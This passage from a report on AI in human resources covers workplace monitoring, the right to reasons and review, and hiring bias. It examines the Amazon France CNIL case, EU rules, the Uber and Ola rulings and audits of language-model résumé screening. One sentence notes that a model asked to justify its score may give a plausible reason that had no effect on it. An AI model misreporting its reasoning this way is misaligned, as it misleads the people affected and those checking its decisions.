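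| Safety exception | Narrow | None in Article 7 | Unclear |

### Amazon's scanners in France

None of these rules would have decided the best-known European case on workplace monitoring, which concerned ordinary productivity data. Workers in Amazon's French warehouses carry scanners that record each item they handle. In December 2023, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the company €32 million over the system and over failings in its video surveillance. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) objected to three indicators:

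- "stow machine gun" reported an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one;
- "idle time" reported scanner pauses of ten minutes or more;
- "latency" reported pauses of between one and ten minutes.

The CNIL accepted that a business like Amazon's needs scanners and precise tracking of goods. But it found that the indicators could require workers to justify every interruption, and that close surveillance put them under continuous pressure. It also objected to Amazon keeping every worker's detailed data and statistics for 31 days. It reasoned that supervisors could use live data to help or reassign people, and that weekly totals were enough for appraisals and training.

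Amazon defended its idle-time alerts by saying they helped it investigate supply-chain problems. But SecurityWeek reported that the company promised to switch off the speed signal and raise the idle threshold from 10 to 30 minutes.

It also appealed, and on 23 December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, overturned part of the decision. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a digest of national rulings, reports that the court found all three indicators lawful, because they did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required or intrude excessively on workers' privacy and working conditions. The court still found it illegal to keep all the indicators for 31 days, but it cut the fine to €15 million.

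The court and the CNIL disagreed sharply about the indicators. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* sets out the court's reasoning. The speed signal applied to only one of four tasks and was used to catch storage errors, not to make anyone work faster. The idle-time indicator ignored short pauses, and the latency indicator covered only the minutes around scheduled breaks. These are good reasons to think the indicators were narrower than the CNIL had suggested, but they do not settle what a manager may do with an alert. In the American warehouse described earlier, a similar measure of idle time led to a written warning over 34 minutes.

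The surviving part of the fine matters most for non-domination. Suppose a worker makes 2,000 scans a shift and works 20 shifts in the 31 days. The employer then holds 40,000 records. If one in a thousand looks irregular, a manager who dislikes the worker can find 40 irregularities, though almost anyone's record would contain as many. If the employer kept only weekly totals, the manager would have four or five figures to compare with everyone else's.

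### Testing the employer's reasons

Employers have good reasons to monitor. A sensor can raise the alarm when someone collapses alone in a cold store. Employees sometimes steal stock, and monitoring can help detect it. Records can also protect a worker whose manager calls her lazy because he dislikes her, and if all monitoring were forbidden, she would have only her word against his.

The employer still has to justify the particular data it collects for each purpose. The Commission's approach to the safety exception works well for monitoring in general. The employer must show an objective need, rather than its own convenience, and check whether something less intrusive would serve. The cold-store alarm has to detect that a person has stopped moving, but it doesn't require a history of that person's movements. If Amazon wants to find a jammed conveyor, the alert should include a location but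 doesn't need a name. Amazon's offer of a 30-minute threshold also suggests that it could manage without the ten-minute threshold the court allowed.

To investigate theft, an employer can first compare stock counts between shifts, then put a camera over the shelves where goods go missing and set a date for removing it. Using AI to read employees' faces for nervousness would be illegal in the EU and would also flag many honest people who dislike cameras.

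The strongest argument for monitoring workers is that it makes evaluation fairer, but this justifies less monitoring than employers tend to think, because weekly totals can show that a worker met her targets. If a dispute is about what happened on one afternoon, she needs the detailed record as much as her manager does, so an employer that cites fairness as a reason for monitoring should give her a copy.

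### What to build and how to check it

Data minimisation means collecting only the data needed for a stated purpose and keeping it no longer than necessary. For each item of data, the deployer should record which decision it is used for, the least detailed form that would be enough, and when the system deletes it. An auditor can test whether an item is needed by rerunning past decisions without it on a copy of the system. If the decisions are no worse, the deployer should stop collecting that item.

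Data minimisation can conflict with the AI Act's requirement to keep logs for at least six months, since those logs may contain details about workers. The provider should therefore store the logs separately and open them only for audits, complaints and legal claims. Line managers should have no access, and the system should record everyone who views the logs.

The provider should not offer any score for emotion, health, union sympathy or intention to resign, under those names or softer ones such as "engagement" or "flight risk". A general performance score can still contain such an inference, so an auditor can test for it with pairs of invented workers who are identical except that one has messaged a union representative or taken time off for a medical appointment. Both workers should get the same scores and shifts. Real union members may differ from their colleagues in other ways that the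 software picks up, so a trusted third party should also compare the scores of members and non-members, without giving the employer any names.

Off-hours silence requires the software to collect nothing between shifts and never to penalise a worker for leaving a message unanswered in that time. The same should apply during breaks, except for recording that a break took place. An auditor can carry a test phone home overnight, send it a few shift offers, and check in the morning that the system has stored no location and lowered no score.

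People who refuse a tool need an alternative they can use without losing pay or standing. Someone who does not want a face scan at the gate could use a badge, and if the badge queue takes four minutes longer, those minutes should be paid. The system should not report the refusal to managers or use it in any score. The deployer should compare the pay, shifts and warnings of people who refused with those of similar colleagues. If only 30 of 600 people refuse, a difference of a few warnings could be due to chance, so an auditor would also have to read the individual cases.

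Sometimes there is no safe alternative to a tracking tag. A rescue team may need to locate everyone in a mine after a fire, and one miner without a tag could send rescuers into danger. In such cases the employer should not ask for consent, because a consent form that nobody can refuse is really an order. It should justify the tag by the danger, agree with the workers' representatives on who may see the locations and when, and delete the data once everyone is back above ground.

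## Dignity: being given reasons and a hearing

Two mine operators might require everyone underground to wear the same tag. One explains why and answers miners who object, while the other just hands out the tags. The tags collect the same data and protect the miners equally well in a fire, but only the first operator treats the miners as people who can understand reasons and offer their own. Workers who complain that a system treats them "like a number" are usually objecting to the lack of such treatment.

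### Standing and treatment

Dignity, in the sense that matters for HR decisions, has two parts. The first is people's standing as agents who can give reasons, weigh the reasons of others and act on them. The second is treatment that respects this standing. An employer cannot take away a worker's standing, just as a thief cannot take away the victim's ownership, but it can treat the worker as if they had none.

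In *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, the legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen makes a similar division and traces both parts to the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. Every employer uses people as a means of getting parcels packed or phones answered. An employer treats them merely as a means when it ignores that they have reasons of their own. Critics object that this leaves out people who cannot reason, such as small children. Ulgen replies that the human capacity for reason counts whether or not someone is using it. That reply is weakest for a person who will never have the capacity, but nearly all applicants and workers can give and take reasons, so the dispute matters little here.

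An employer can violate someone's dignity without harming their welfare, invading their privacy or reaching an unfair outcome. If a company dismisses a man with two years' pay and refuses to tell him why, he may be better off than before, but he has had no chance to answer. Software that rejects a woman based on the résumé she sent has not invaded her privacy, but it may have misread the résumé and left her no way to point this out. The outcome may be fair because the best candidate got the job, even though the employer deleted every other applicant's questions unread.

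To test whether a decision respected someone's dignity, an auditor asks whether that person could have learned the real reason for it in time to respond, and whether a good response could have changed the decision.

### The argument against fully automated decisions

The case against leaving grave decisions to software has three premises:

1. An employer that makes a grave decision about someone owes that person consideration, as someone who can answer.
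2. If nobody considered the person, the employer has not given them what it owes.
3. An HR decision system does not consider people in the relevant sense.

If all three are true, an employer that lets software alone dismiss people wrongs them even when every dismissal is correct.

The first premise is strong for dismissals and weaker for job applications. An employer owes more to someone who has worked there for ten years than to a stranger, and it can hardly owe each of 1,000 applicants a careful reading. But it invited them to spend an evening on an application when it advertised the job, so it owes them something.

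Many defenders of screening software object to the second premise by pointing out that recruiters also reject people in seconds. They are right that a recruiter who only glances at a résumé has hardly considered the applicant. But this is a reason to criticise hurried recruiters as well as software, and it does not show that applicants are owed nothing.

A better objection is that an employer can consider a whole class of people at once. A haulage firm that rejects every driver without a licence has thought about what the job requires, and it need not consider each unlicensed applicant separately. The rule fails only in unusual cases, such as a man whose licence arrives on Friday. Ulgen gives a similar example, in which software rejects an incomplete application for a health test, although a human official could have worked out whether the missing information mattered. So thinking about the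 rule in advance is enough only if somebody will listen when a person says that it does not fit their case. A person must therefore be available to reconsider any decision, and must reconsider a dismissal before it takes effect, but need not make every decision from scratch.

The third premise is the one that progress in AI is most likely to undermine. Ulgen argues that algorithms cannot exercise reflective judgement, which means finding the right principle for a case that no existing rule covers. But a language model can now read a covering letter, ask about a gap in employment and change its ranking based on the answer. It may well handle an incomplete form better than a tired clerk.

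Accountability is a safer basis for the premise. A worker can ask a manager to defend a decision, and blame her if she cannot. Software has no reputation or job to lose, and nobody can hold it to a promise. The employer is often legally responsible for its software, and that is enough as long as a person at the firm will take up the case and either defend the decision or change it. A worker who can reach only a form that returns the same score has nobody to answer for the decision.

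A manager who dismisses people because he slept badly shows them less respect than an employer who applies a published rule to everyone, since workers can at least read the rule and argue with it. A secret score has the same defect as the manager, however consistent it is, because workers can't find out what counted against them. Respect depends on giving workers reasons and a hearing, so either a person or a program can make the first decision.

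Some people would rather be judged by software than by a person. A woman who expects a male manager to belittle her, for example, may sensibly choose software, and it would be odd to overrule her in the name of her own dignity. But choosing software to judge her first does not mean she has given up her claim to hear the reasons for the decision and respond to them.

### Who seems fairer, a person or a program?

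Experiments can measure whether people feel respected, but the ratings conflict and are only indirect evidence about dignity, because a polite lie can also make someone feel respected.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Replacing Humans* (2024), people with work experience imagined that they had applied for a job and that either AI or a human had screened their résumé. In one experiment with 189 people, they rated the fairness of the procedure on a five-point scale at 3.92 for a human and 2.63 for AI. That experiment also varied the outcome, and the gap was wider when the applicant was rejected. In another experiment, with 215 people, the ratings were 3.39 for a human and 2.80 for AI. *When AI is Perceived to Be Fairer than a Human* (2023) found the opposite. Its participants thought an algorithm's decision about a job seeker was fairer and more trustworthy than a person's, and they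 reacted worse to rejection by a human than to the same rejection by AI.

The participants' role probably explains much of this. In the 2024 experiments they were the applicants, whereas in the 2023 study they seem to have judged a decision about somebody else. An onlooker may mainly want to know that the employer had no favourites, and software appears to have none. An applicant also wants someone to notice what is unusual about her.

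Role does not explain all the findings, though. *For me or against me* reports six experiments with 2,794 people on decisions that helped or hurt the participants themselves. When a decision was unfavourable, people saw AI as fairer than a human because it seemed unemotional. The task also matters. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, found 14 studies that compared human and algorithmic decisions, with ambiguous results. People tended to prefer humans for tasks that seemed to need intuition or attention to particular circumstances. Résumé screening can look like judgement or like sorting, so the way researchers describe it can change the result.

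Small changes in how the AI is described have large effects. In the second 2024 experiment, scenarios that presented the AI as a specialist scored 3.86 for procedural fairness, compared with 2.37 when it was presented as a general system. This difference is larger than the gap between human and AI in either experiment.

In an experiment reported in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022) asked 446 North American workers directly about respect. The workers read short scenarios about hiring, training, bonuses, work allocation, promotion and dismissal, in which a manager or an AI made a decision for or against them.

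| Average rating | AI, bad news | Manager, bad news | AI, good news | Manager, good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful treatment (1–5) | 2.92 | 3.06 | 3.29 | 3.88 |
| Feeling treated like an object (1–5) | 3.62 | 3.05 | 3.42 | 2.53 |
| Trust in the decision-maker (1–5) | 2.72 | 2.98 | 3.31 | 3.78 |
| Appropriateness of the decision-maker (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.55 | 4.41 | 5.49 |

After bad news, people's ratings of respect did not differ statistically significantly between AI and manager. A possible reason is that, in the sample scenario Bankins and colleagues published, the manager looks at the same data as the AI and reaches the same result, without explaining it or talking to the worker. People may find such a manager little more respectful than software. They also rated good news from AI as more respectful than bad news from a manager, so these scales partly measure whether people got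 what they wanted.

But workers did feel more like objects when AI decided, whether the news was good or bad. Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*, likewise found that people see algorithmic evaluation as lacking respect and dignity, apart from any bias they suspect. If so, an employer that removes every bias from its model will still get complaints. *Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* reports a similar result for people in actual jobs, where the link between algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction was explained mainly by feeling dehumanised rather than by workload. The study did not test whether explanations or appeals would help.

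### What job seekers choose

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested whether people want an appeal only because it might correct a mistake. They asked 1,919 job seekers in the United States to make eight choices, each between two hiring systems. They varied each system's features at random, including the share of qualified applicants it wrongly rejected (10, 20 or 30 per cent).

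| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance that a job seeker chose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides, with AI suggesting or screening first | 27.2 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option to ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

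Job seekers valued an appeal about as much in a system that wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good applicants as in one that wrongly rejects 30 per cent. If they wanted appeals only to undo mistakes, they should have valued them much more in the second system. This fits the idea that people want a hearing partly for its own sake, but Wang and colleagues mention two other explanations. Job seekers may expect appeals to fail in a system that makes many mistakes, or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. The choices were also hypothetical, and the imaginary appeals required no time or effort.

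Job seekers in the study also preferred a system in which AI makes suggestions and a human decides to one in which AI screens people out first, but only by 3 percentage points, and this preference did not grow with the error rate. Yet a human sees the applications that the AI would reject only in the first system. Many respondents apparently cared that a human was involved without asking whether that human would read their application, which complicates relying on what applicants say they want.

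Advice based on perceptions can work against dignity. The 2024 study of résumé screening recommends that managers avoid telling applicants about rejections where they can. That might protect a firm's ratings, but it leaves applicants waiting for an answer and unable to challenge the decision. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* gives better advice, based on a survey of nearly 250 people after an online application exercise. It says employers should not try to convince applicants that their AI is unbiased, because applicants will not believe it and may resent the attempt. Unlike an assurance, a reason gives applicants something they can check.

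### Rights to reasons and review

The European Union's Platform Work Directive sets out a procedure for giving workers reasons and a hearing. Before recruitment starts, platforms must tell applicants about the automated systems they will face. They must tell workers about the systems that affect them by the first working day. For systems that make or support decisions, the notice must cover the main parameters, their relative importance, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment.

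Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation of any individual decision that an automated system made or supported, and to discuss it with a contact person who has the necessary competence, training and authority. When a platform suspends or closes an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks. If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. It must also prevent similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or ceasing to use it.

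Article 11 does not guarantee a hearing before the decision, so a courier who earns €90 a day and works ten days a fortnight could lose €900 while she waits for a reply. The deadline for correction is also badly drafted, as it runs for two weeks from "the adoption of the decision". If this means the original decision, a courier who asks for a review on day 10 may not get her reply until day 24, ten days after the deadline. The article probably does not help rejected applicants either, because it covers people who perform platform work and, unlike the articles on notice and forbidden data, does not mention recruitment.

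Article 86 of the AI Act covers applicants and conventional employers. When a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can require the deployer to give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 86 itself, but it did postpone the rules that define high-risk systems, on which the article depends. An applicant would therefore probably struggle to rely on it before December 2027.

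When the General Data Protection Regulation permits a solely automated decision, it already gives people the right to human intervention and the right to contest the result.

| | Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | AI Act, Article 86 | General Data Protection Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those an automated system makes or supports | Those based on a high-risk system's output, if the effect is significant | Solely automated ones, if the effect is significant |
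| Explanation | Yes, in writing for the gravest decisions | Yes | Yes, on request |
| Review | Written reply within two weeks | None | Human intervention, normally within a month |
| Correction or compensation | Yes | None | Compensation for damage from a breach |

A dispute over a phone contract clarified what an explanation under the privacy law must contain. An Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to the legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She wanted to know how the agency had reached its result.

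According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Giving her the algorithm is not enough, because hardly anyone could use it to understand the decision. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the person may see. The ruling concerned credit, but the provision the Court interpreted also applies to an employer's solely automated decisions.

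### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had used the same regulation two years earlier. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without telling them exactly what they were accused of doing. A lower court accepted in 2021 that Uber's staff had investigated the cases. But in April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown its staff's involvement to be much more than symbolic, and noted that the drivers had not had a chance to put their side to those staff. It therefore applied the rules on solely automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain why it had closed the accounts.

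In the Ola case, the court required Ola to explain automated processes, including a fraud probability score and an earnings profile used to allocate rides. Both companies had argued that openness would expose trade secrets or help fraudsters. The court did not accept this as a general reason for withholding the information.

A driver who is told only that she committed "fraud" cannot defend herself. She might be able to explain a detour or a cancelled trip, but only if the company tells her which trip it means. The Uber drivers' case also shows why a deadline matters. About two and a half years passed between their legal challenge and the appeal ruling, and few people can wait that long to find out why they lost their income.

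### Two letters to a courier

A delivery platform might suspend a courier and tell her, "We reviewed several factors, including delivery accuracy, customer feedback and unusual activity." This may all be true, but she cannot answer it because it doesn't say what she allegedly did.

A useful letter would list the three orders that the courier marked as delivered in March while her phone was more than 500 metres from the customer's address. It would also explain that couriers are suspended after three such cases in a month, and that her speed and ratings played no part. The courier now remembers that one of the customers asked her to bring the food to the station, and she still has the message. Without that order, she has only two cases, which is too few for a suspension.

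Decisive facts are harder to identify when a trained model adds up many features. Suppose an applicant for a payroll job scores 61 when the cutoff is 65, and the model deducted eight points because it found no experience with the firm's accounting software. With that experience, she would have scored 69. If she has used the software for years under its old name, she can say so. Another year of general experience would have added only three points, leaving her at 64, so a letter citing a general lack of experience would point her to the wrong remedy.

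In more complex models the features interact, so nobody can read off points like this. The provider can still change one fact at a time, rerun the application and see whether the result changes. It should not just ask a language model to justify its score, because the model may write a plausible reason that had no effect on the score.

Sometimes an applicant is rejected for a reason that has nothing to do with her. In the earlier example of 1,000 applications, an honest employer would have to tell applicant 51 that the recruiter had time to read only 50. Employers may find this embarrassing, but it is more useful to her than an invented weakness, which she might spend months trying to correct.

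### Consulting workers' representatives

The courier can dispute the facts in her letter on her own. But if she thinks 500 metres is too short a distance in a district of tower blocks with poor satellite reception, she is disputing the rule, and one complaint is unlikely to change it. Workers' representatives can collect similar cases and object to the rule before it affects anyone else.

The directive requires platforms to inform and consult these representatives before making decisions likely to introduce or substantially change automated systems. The representatives can bring in an expert of their choice if they need one, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay proportionate costs. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate with the representatives how the systems' individual decisions affect people. If there are no representatives, the platform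 must inform workers directly in writing, though they then have nobody to negotiate for them.

For *Stakeholder-specific adoption of AI in HRM* (2025), researchers at the University of Graz in Austria held three workshops with 12 current and prospective workers' representatives. The group considered personnel selection the most critical use of AI. One member feared that software would reject an applicant with only two years' experience, even if the department head would have hired that person for other skills. Another, however, thought a computer would probably be more objective than a human.

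The representatives chose the strictest form of human control, in which a person can overrule the system at every step. They wanted continuous monitoring, including tests with fictitious people, but most saw little use in documenting every processing step because they thought nobody would look at the records. One member suggested that a person should check a sample of negative decisions. A trade union federation helped choose the participants, who received training in AI first, so their views are better evidence of what informed representatives ask for than of what most workers think.

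Representatives chosen by current staff have little reason to defend the interests of people who were never hired. For screening systems, the deployer should therefore also consult a few recent applicants, including some it rejected, and pay them for their time.

The employer should answer each objection from workers' representatives in writing and give its reasons, even if consultation gives the representatives no veto. An auditor can compare those answers with the system's settings. If representatives have raised 40 objections in two years and no setting has changed, the employer may have been right each time, but the auditor should read the answers closely.

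### What to build and how to check it

Before people apply or start work, the deployer should give them notice of which decisions the system affects, what information it uses and how to reach a person. An auditor can test the notice by asking a few people who do not work in HR to read it and predict what would happen in some simple cases. If they cannot, the notice is too vague.

The provider should make the system store the decisive facts and the threshold for each consequential decision, and the deployer should include them in the letter telling the worker the decision. To check these letters, an auditor can pick 50 at random and rerun the cases in a copy of the system with the stated facts changed. If a result stays the same, that letter did not name the facts that decided the case.

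To give workers a hearing, the deployer should name a contact person and answer requests for review within two weeks. Suspensions and dismissals should not take effect until it has answered, unless someone is in danger, in which case pay should continue. The reply has to address what the worker said. If the courier writes about the station and gets back a paragraph on the importance of accurate deliveries, she has not had a hearing, even if the reply arrives on time.

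Hearings for applicants take less time than employers may fear. If one in ten of the 950 rejected applicants asks for a review and each review takes ten minutes, the total is just under 16 hours, compared with 83 hours to read every application. Those who ask will tend to be the more confident applicants, so the employer still needs to read a random sample of applications from those who don't.

**Correction.** When a review finds a mistake, the deployer should restore the person's account, lost pay and rating, and then look for others affected by the same mistake. If satellite errors around one tower block led to the courier's suspension, the platform should reopen every suspension that relied on deliveries there, including those of couriers who never complained.

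Giving a worker full reasons can endanger someone else. Suppose a customer reports that a courier threatened her at her door. If the platform gives him the date and address, he can work out who complained, but if it tells him only about "a safety report", he cannot defend himself. The platform could suspend him on full pay and tell him what he is accused of saying and doing, without giving the address. An independent reviewer with access to the whole file could then question both the courier and the customer. If the reviewer finds that the courier cannot have a fair chance to answer without knowing which delivery it was, the platform should either tell him and protect the customer, or not use the report to dismiss him. It could still stop sending him to her address.

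## Equal treatment: discrimination and arbitrary rejection

An employer can give every rejected applicant a true reason and a proper hearing and still discriminate. Suppose it rejects everyone without five unbroken years of work and tells them so. The rule excludes far more mothers than fathers, but detecting this requires comparing many decisions, which an individual applicant who sees only one rejection letter cannot do.

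### Four ways to reject someone wrongly

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. Software does this if it scores a résumé lower when the only change is from a name common among white Americans to one common among Black Americans. An auditor can check for this by making the same swap on a test copy. In Europe, direct discrimination need not be intentional, but the American equivalent, disparate treatment, generally requires proof of intent.

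Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in European law, occurs when a rule or score ignores group membership but excludes a larger share of one group and isn't necessary for the job. An auditor compares the groups' selection rates and, if they differ, asks the employer to show that the requirement predicts good work. A rule that bookkeepers must have five unbroken years of employment would probably fail, because a break to raise a child is weak evidence of how well someone keeps books.

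An employer fails to accommodate a disability when it refuses a reasonable adjustment that would let a disabled person show they can do the job. The employer is at fault here for treating everyone the same. For example, a two-minute limit on recorded answers applies to all applicants, but one who stammers may need four minutes. The auditor has to find out whether she could have got the extra time without harming her chances.

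A rejection is arbitrary when there is no good reason for it, whichever group the person belongs to. If software gives higher scores to résumés saved in one file format, it may reject equal shares of men and women, or of old and young. Discrimination law would offer these applicants little help, but they have still been rejected for no good reason. An auditor can look for arbitrariness by checking whether the score predicts performance at work and whether it stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes.

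### How a model learns to do it

A trained model can cause all of these wrongs without containing any rule about a group. Bias is especially hard to notice in the labels, which are the past outcomes the model learns to predict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women all did good work, but their managers rated 80 of the men and only 60 of the women as "strong". A model that predicts these ratings well will score women lower. If the provider checks the model against the same ratings, it will look accurate, because the ratings contain the same prejudice.

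Deleting the column for sex or race does not solve this, since other features, called proxies, can carry much of the same information. Attendance at Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, can indicate race, and a gap in employment can indicate illness. Both examples come from the lawsuit against the HR software company Workday described below.

Unrepresentative data cause a different kind of error. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training records belong to people who entered the trade straight from school, and 50 to people who retrained at 45. Among the 950, those with little experience in the trade are mostly new to work altogether and do less well. The model will therefore underrate a retrained applicant who is new to the trade but has 20 years of responsible work behind her. Because only 50 records come from people like her, the mistake barely affects the model's overall accuracy.

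Some applicants cannot provide the input a hiring tool needs. A blind applicant cannot play a game that measures how fast she clicks on coloured shapes, and the software may give her a zero or treat her application as incomplete. One of Workday's tools can return the label "unable to score", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). A hurried recruiter could easily mistake this label for a low score.

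### Thirty per cent and twenty per cent

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are selected. The selection rate ratio is one group's rate divided by another's, usually that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the 1978 US federal guidelines, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the software forwards 300 men and 200 women to a recruiter. The selection rates are 30 and 20 per cent, a ratio of 0.67, so the software fails the test.

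The standard behind this test is demographic parity, which requires that P(selected | woman) = P(selected | man), where the bar means "given that the applicant is". It does not take into account how well applicants could do the job. Demographic parity conditional on qualification requires instead that P(selected | woman, qualified) = P(selected | man, qualified), and that the two probabilities also be equal for unqualified applicants. The overall figures of 300 and 200 fit both of the following cases.

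| | Half the men and a quarter of the women are qualified | Half of each group is qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men selected | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 |
| Qualified women selected | 125 of 250 | 150 of 500 |
| Unqualified men selected | 50 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Unqualified women selected | 75 of 750 | 50 of 500 |
| Ratio among the qualified | 1.00 | 0.60 |

In the first case, the software treats equally qualified men and women alike, and the employer should ask why so few qualified women applied. Perhaps an advertising tool did not show them the vacancy. In the second case, the software is worse than the ratio of 0.67 suggested.

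All this depends on who defines "qualified". If the definition requires five unbroken years of work, many capable mothers count as unqualified, and the ratio among qualified applicants can still look perfect. The definition has to be based on evidence of what the job requires.

The two kinds of parity can also conflict. To reach a ratio of 0.8 in the first case, the employer would have to pass 40 more women. If all 40 were qualified, it would select 66 per cent of qualified women and 50 per cent of qualified men. Reaching the ratio by giving women extra points for being women discriminates directly against men. It is better to compare several models that predict performance about equally well and choose the one with the smallest gap, since such models often differ in whom they reject.

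Sample size also matters when judging a gap in selection rates. If only 20 men and 20 women apply and the software selects six men and four women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is still 0.67. But drawing ten of the 40 names at random would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 72 per cent of the time, and selecting one more woman would lift the ratio to 0.83, enough to pass the four-fifths test. With 1,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a million draws. Selection rates of 30 per cent among 10,000 men and 25.5 per cent among 10,000 women would pass the test, even though chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap, which amounts to 450 women.

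Combining results from different jobs can hide a disparity between groups or even reverse it. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) mentions Stanford University research in which a hiring tool could pass an audit of its total figures and still systematically screen out some groups. Suppose a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women for warehouse jobs, and 10 per cent of men and 7 per cent of women for office jobs. Women's selection rate is 0.7 times men's for both jobs. If 400 women and 100 men apply to the warehouse, and 100 women and 400 men apply to the office, the combined rates are 29.4 per cent for women and 18 per cent for men, so the tool would appear to favour women in an audit of the totals.

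### Audits of language models

Researchers test language models for hiring bias much as they have long tested employers, by submitting résumés that differ only in the applicant's apparent identity. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with identities assigned at random. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They tended to score women higher, and Black men lower, than others with similar qualifications. At a given score cutoff, these differences would change a person's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

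Rozado (2025), in *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 professions and swapped the names within each pair. The models chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time, but when they rated each CV alone, women's advantage was negligible. A product that compares applicants may therefore be biased even if the same model shows little bias when it scores them separately.

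The wording of the task can also affect whether a model discriminates. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details that a real recruiter might include, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black over white and female over male applicants. Instructions not to discriminate, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer removed the gap.

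Wilson and Caliskan (2024) had earlier found the reverse in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested three models that rank résumés by how closely their text resembles a job description. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85 per cent of the comparisons, and female-associated names in only 11 per cent. Unlike a chatbot, these models only turn each text into a list of numbers and measure the distance between the lists, so it is not surprising that their biases differ.

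*BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 12 languages on whether they agreed with pairs of opposite statements about work, and collected 43,200 responses. All ten models' answers favoured female managers and older workers, and supported the view that applicants with employment gaps are equally capable. This is weak evidence of how the models would screen applicants, because a model whose answers favour older workers in general may still give a lower score to a résumé that suggests the applicant is older, such as one listing a degree from 1989.

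In these results, language models do not consistently favour or disfavour any particular group in hiring. Bias against men may be unexpected, but it is just as wrong, and a gap of two percentage points affects 2,000 people in every 100,000. Providers have also replaced most of these models since the tests, so employers cannot rely on published audits of earlier versions. They have to test the current model with their own prompts and the kinds of vacancies they fill.

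### Scores that change for no reason

In Rozado's experiment, the models also chose the CV that came first in the prompt 63.5 per cent of the time. An applicant rejected because her CV came second has not been discriminated against, but the employer cannot give her a valid reason for the rejection.

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for a subtler kind of instability. In one task, a nursing job requires clinical decision-making and patient care equally. Candidate A has three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while B has six and three. The researchers then add C, who has two and five. Because C is worse than A in both respects, adding C should not affect the choice between A and B. But adding such a decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the candidate who was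 better than the decoy in both respects in all six occupations, and GPT-4 in five of them. Warning the models about the decoy did not remove the effect.

Human recruiters make the same mistake, so the mistake is not a reason to go back to using them. But Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could exploit it by sending in a real CV and a slightly worse fake one.

An auditor should measure how many decisions change when only irrelevant details, such as the order of applications, are changed. Comparing selection rates between groups will not detect this instability, because the errors may fall evenly on every group. If shuffling 1,000 applications replaces 12 of the top 50, those 12 places depend partly on the order. The provider can average the results over different orders, as Valkanova and Yordanov did, but the number of possible orders rises from six for three applicants to more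 than 3.6 million for ten. With more than a handful of applicants, the provider has to sample orders at random or score each résumé separately. A stable score can still be arbitrary if it rewards something irrelevant to the job.

### One error, many employers

A manager who rejects applicants for arbitrary reasons does limited damage, because the applicants can apply elsewhere. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is usually not morally wrong. Arbitrariness becomes wrong, they argue, when many organisations use the same algorithm, or different algorithms trained on the same data, and so exclude the same person from a wide range of opportunities without good reason.

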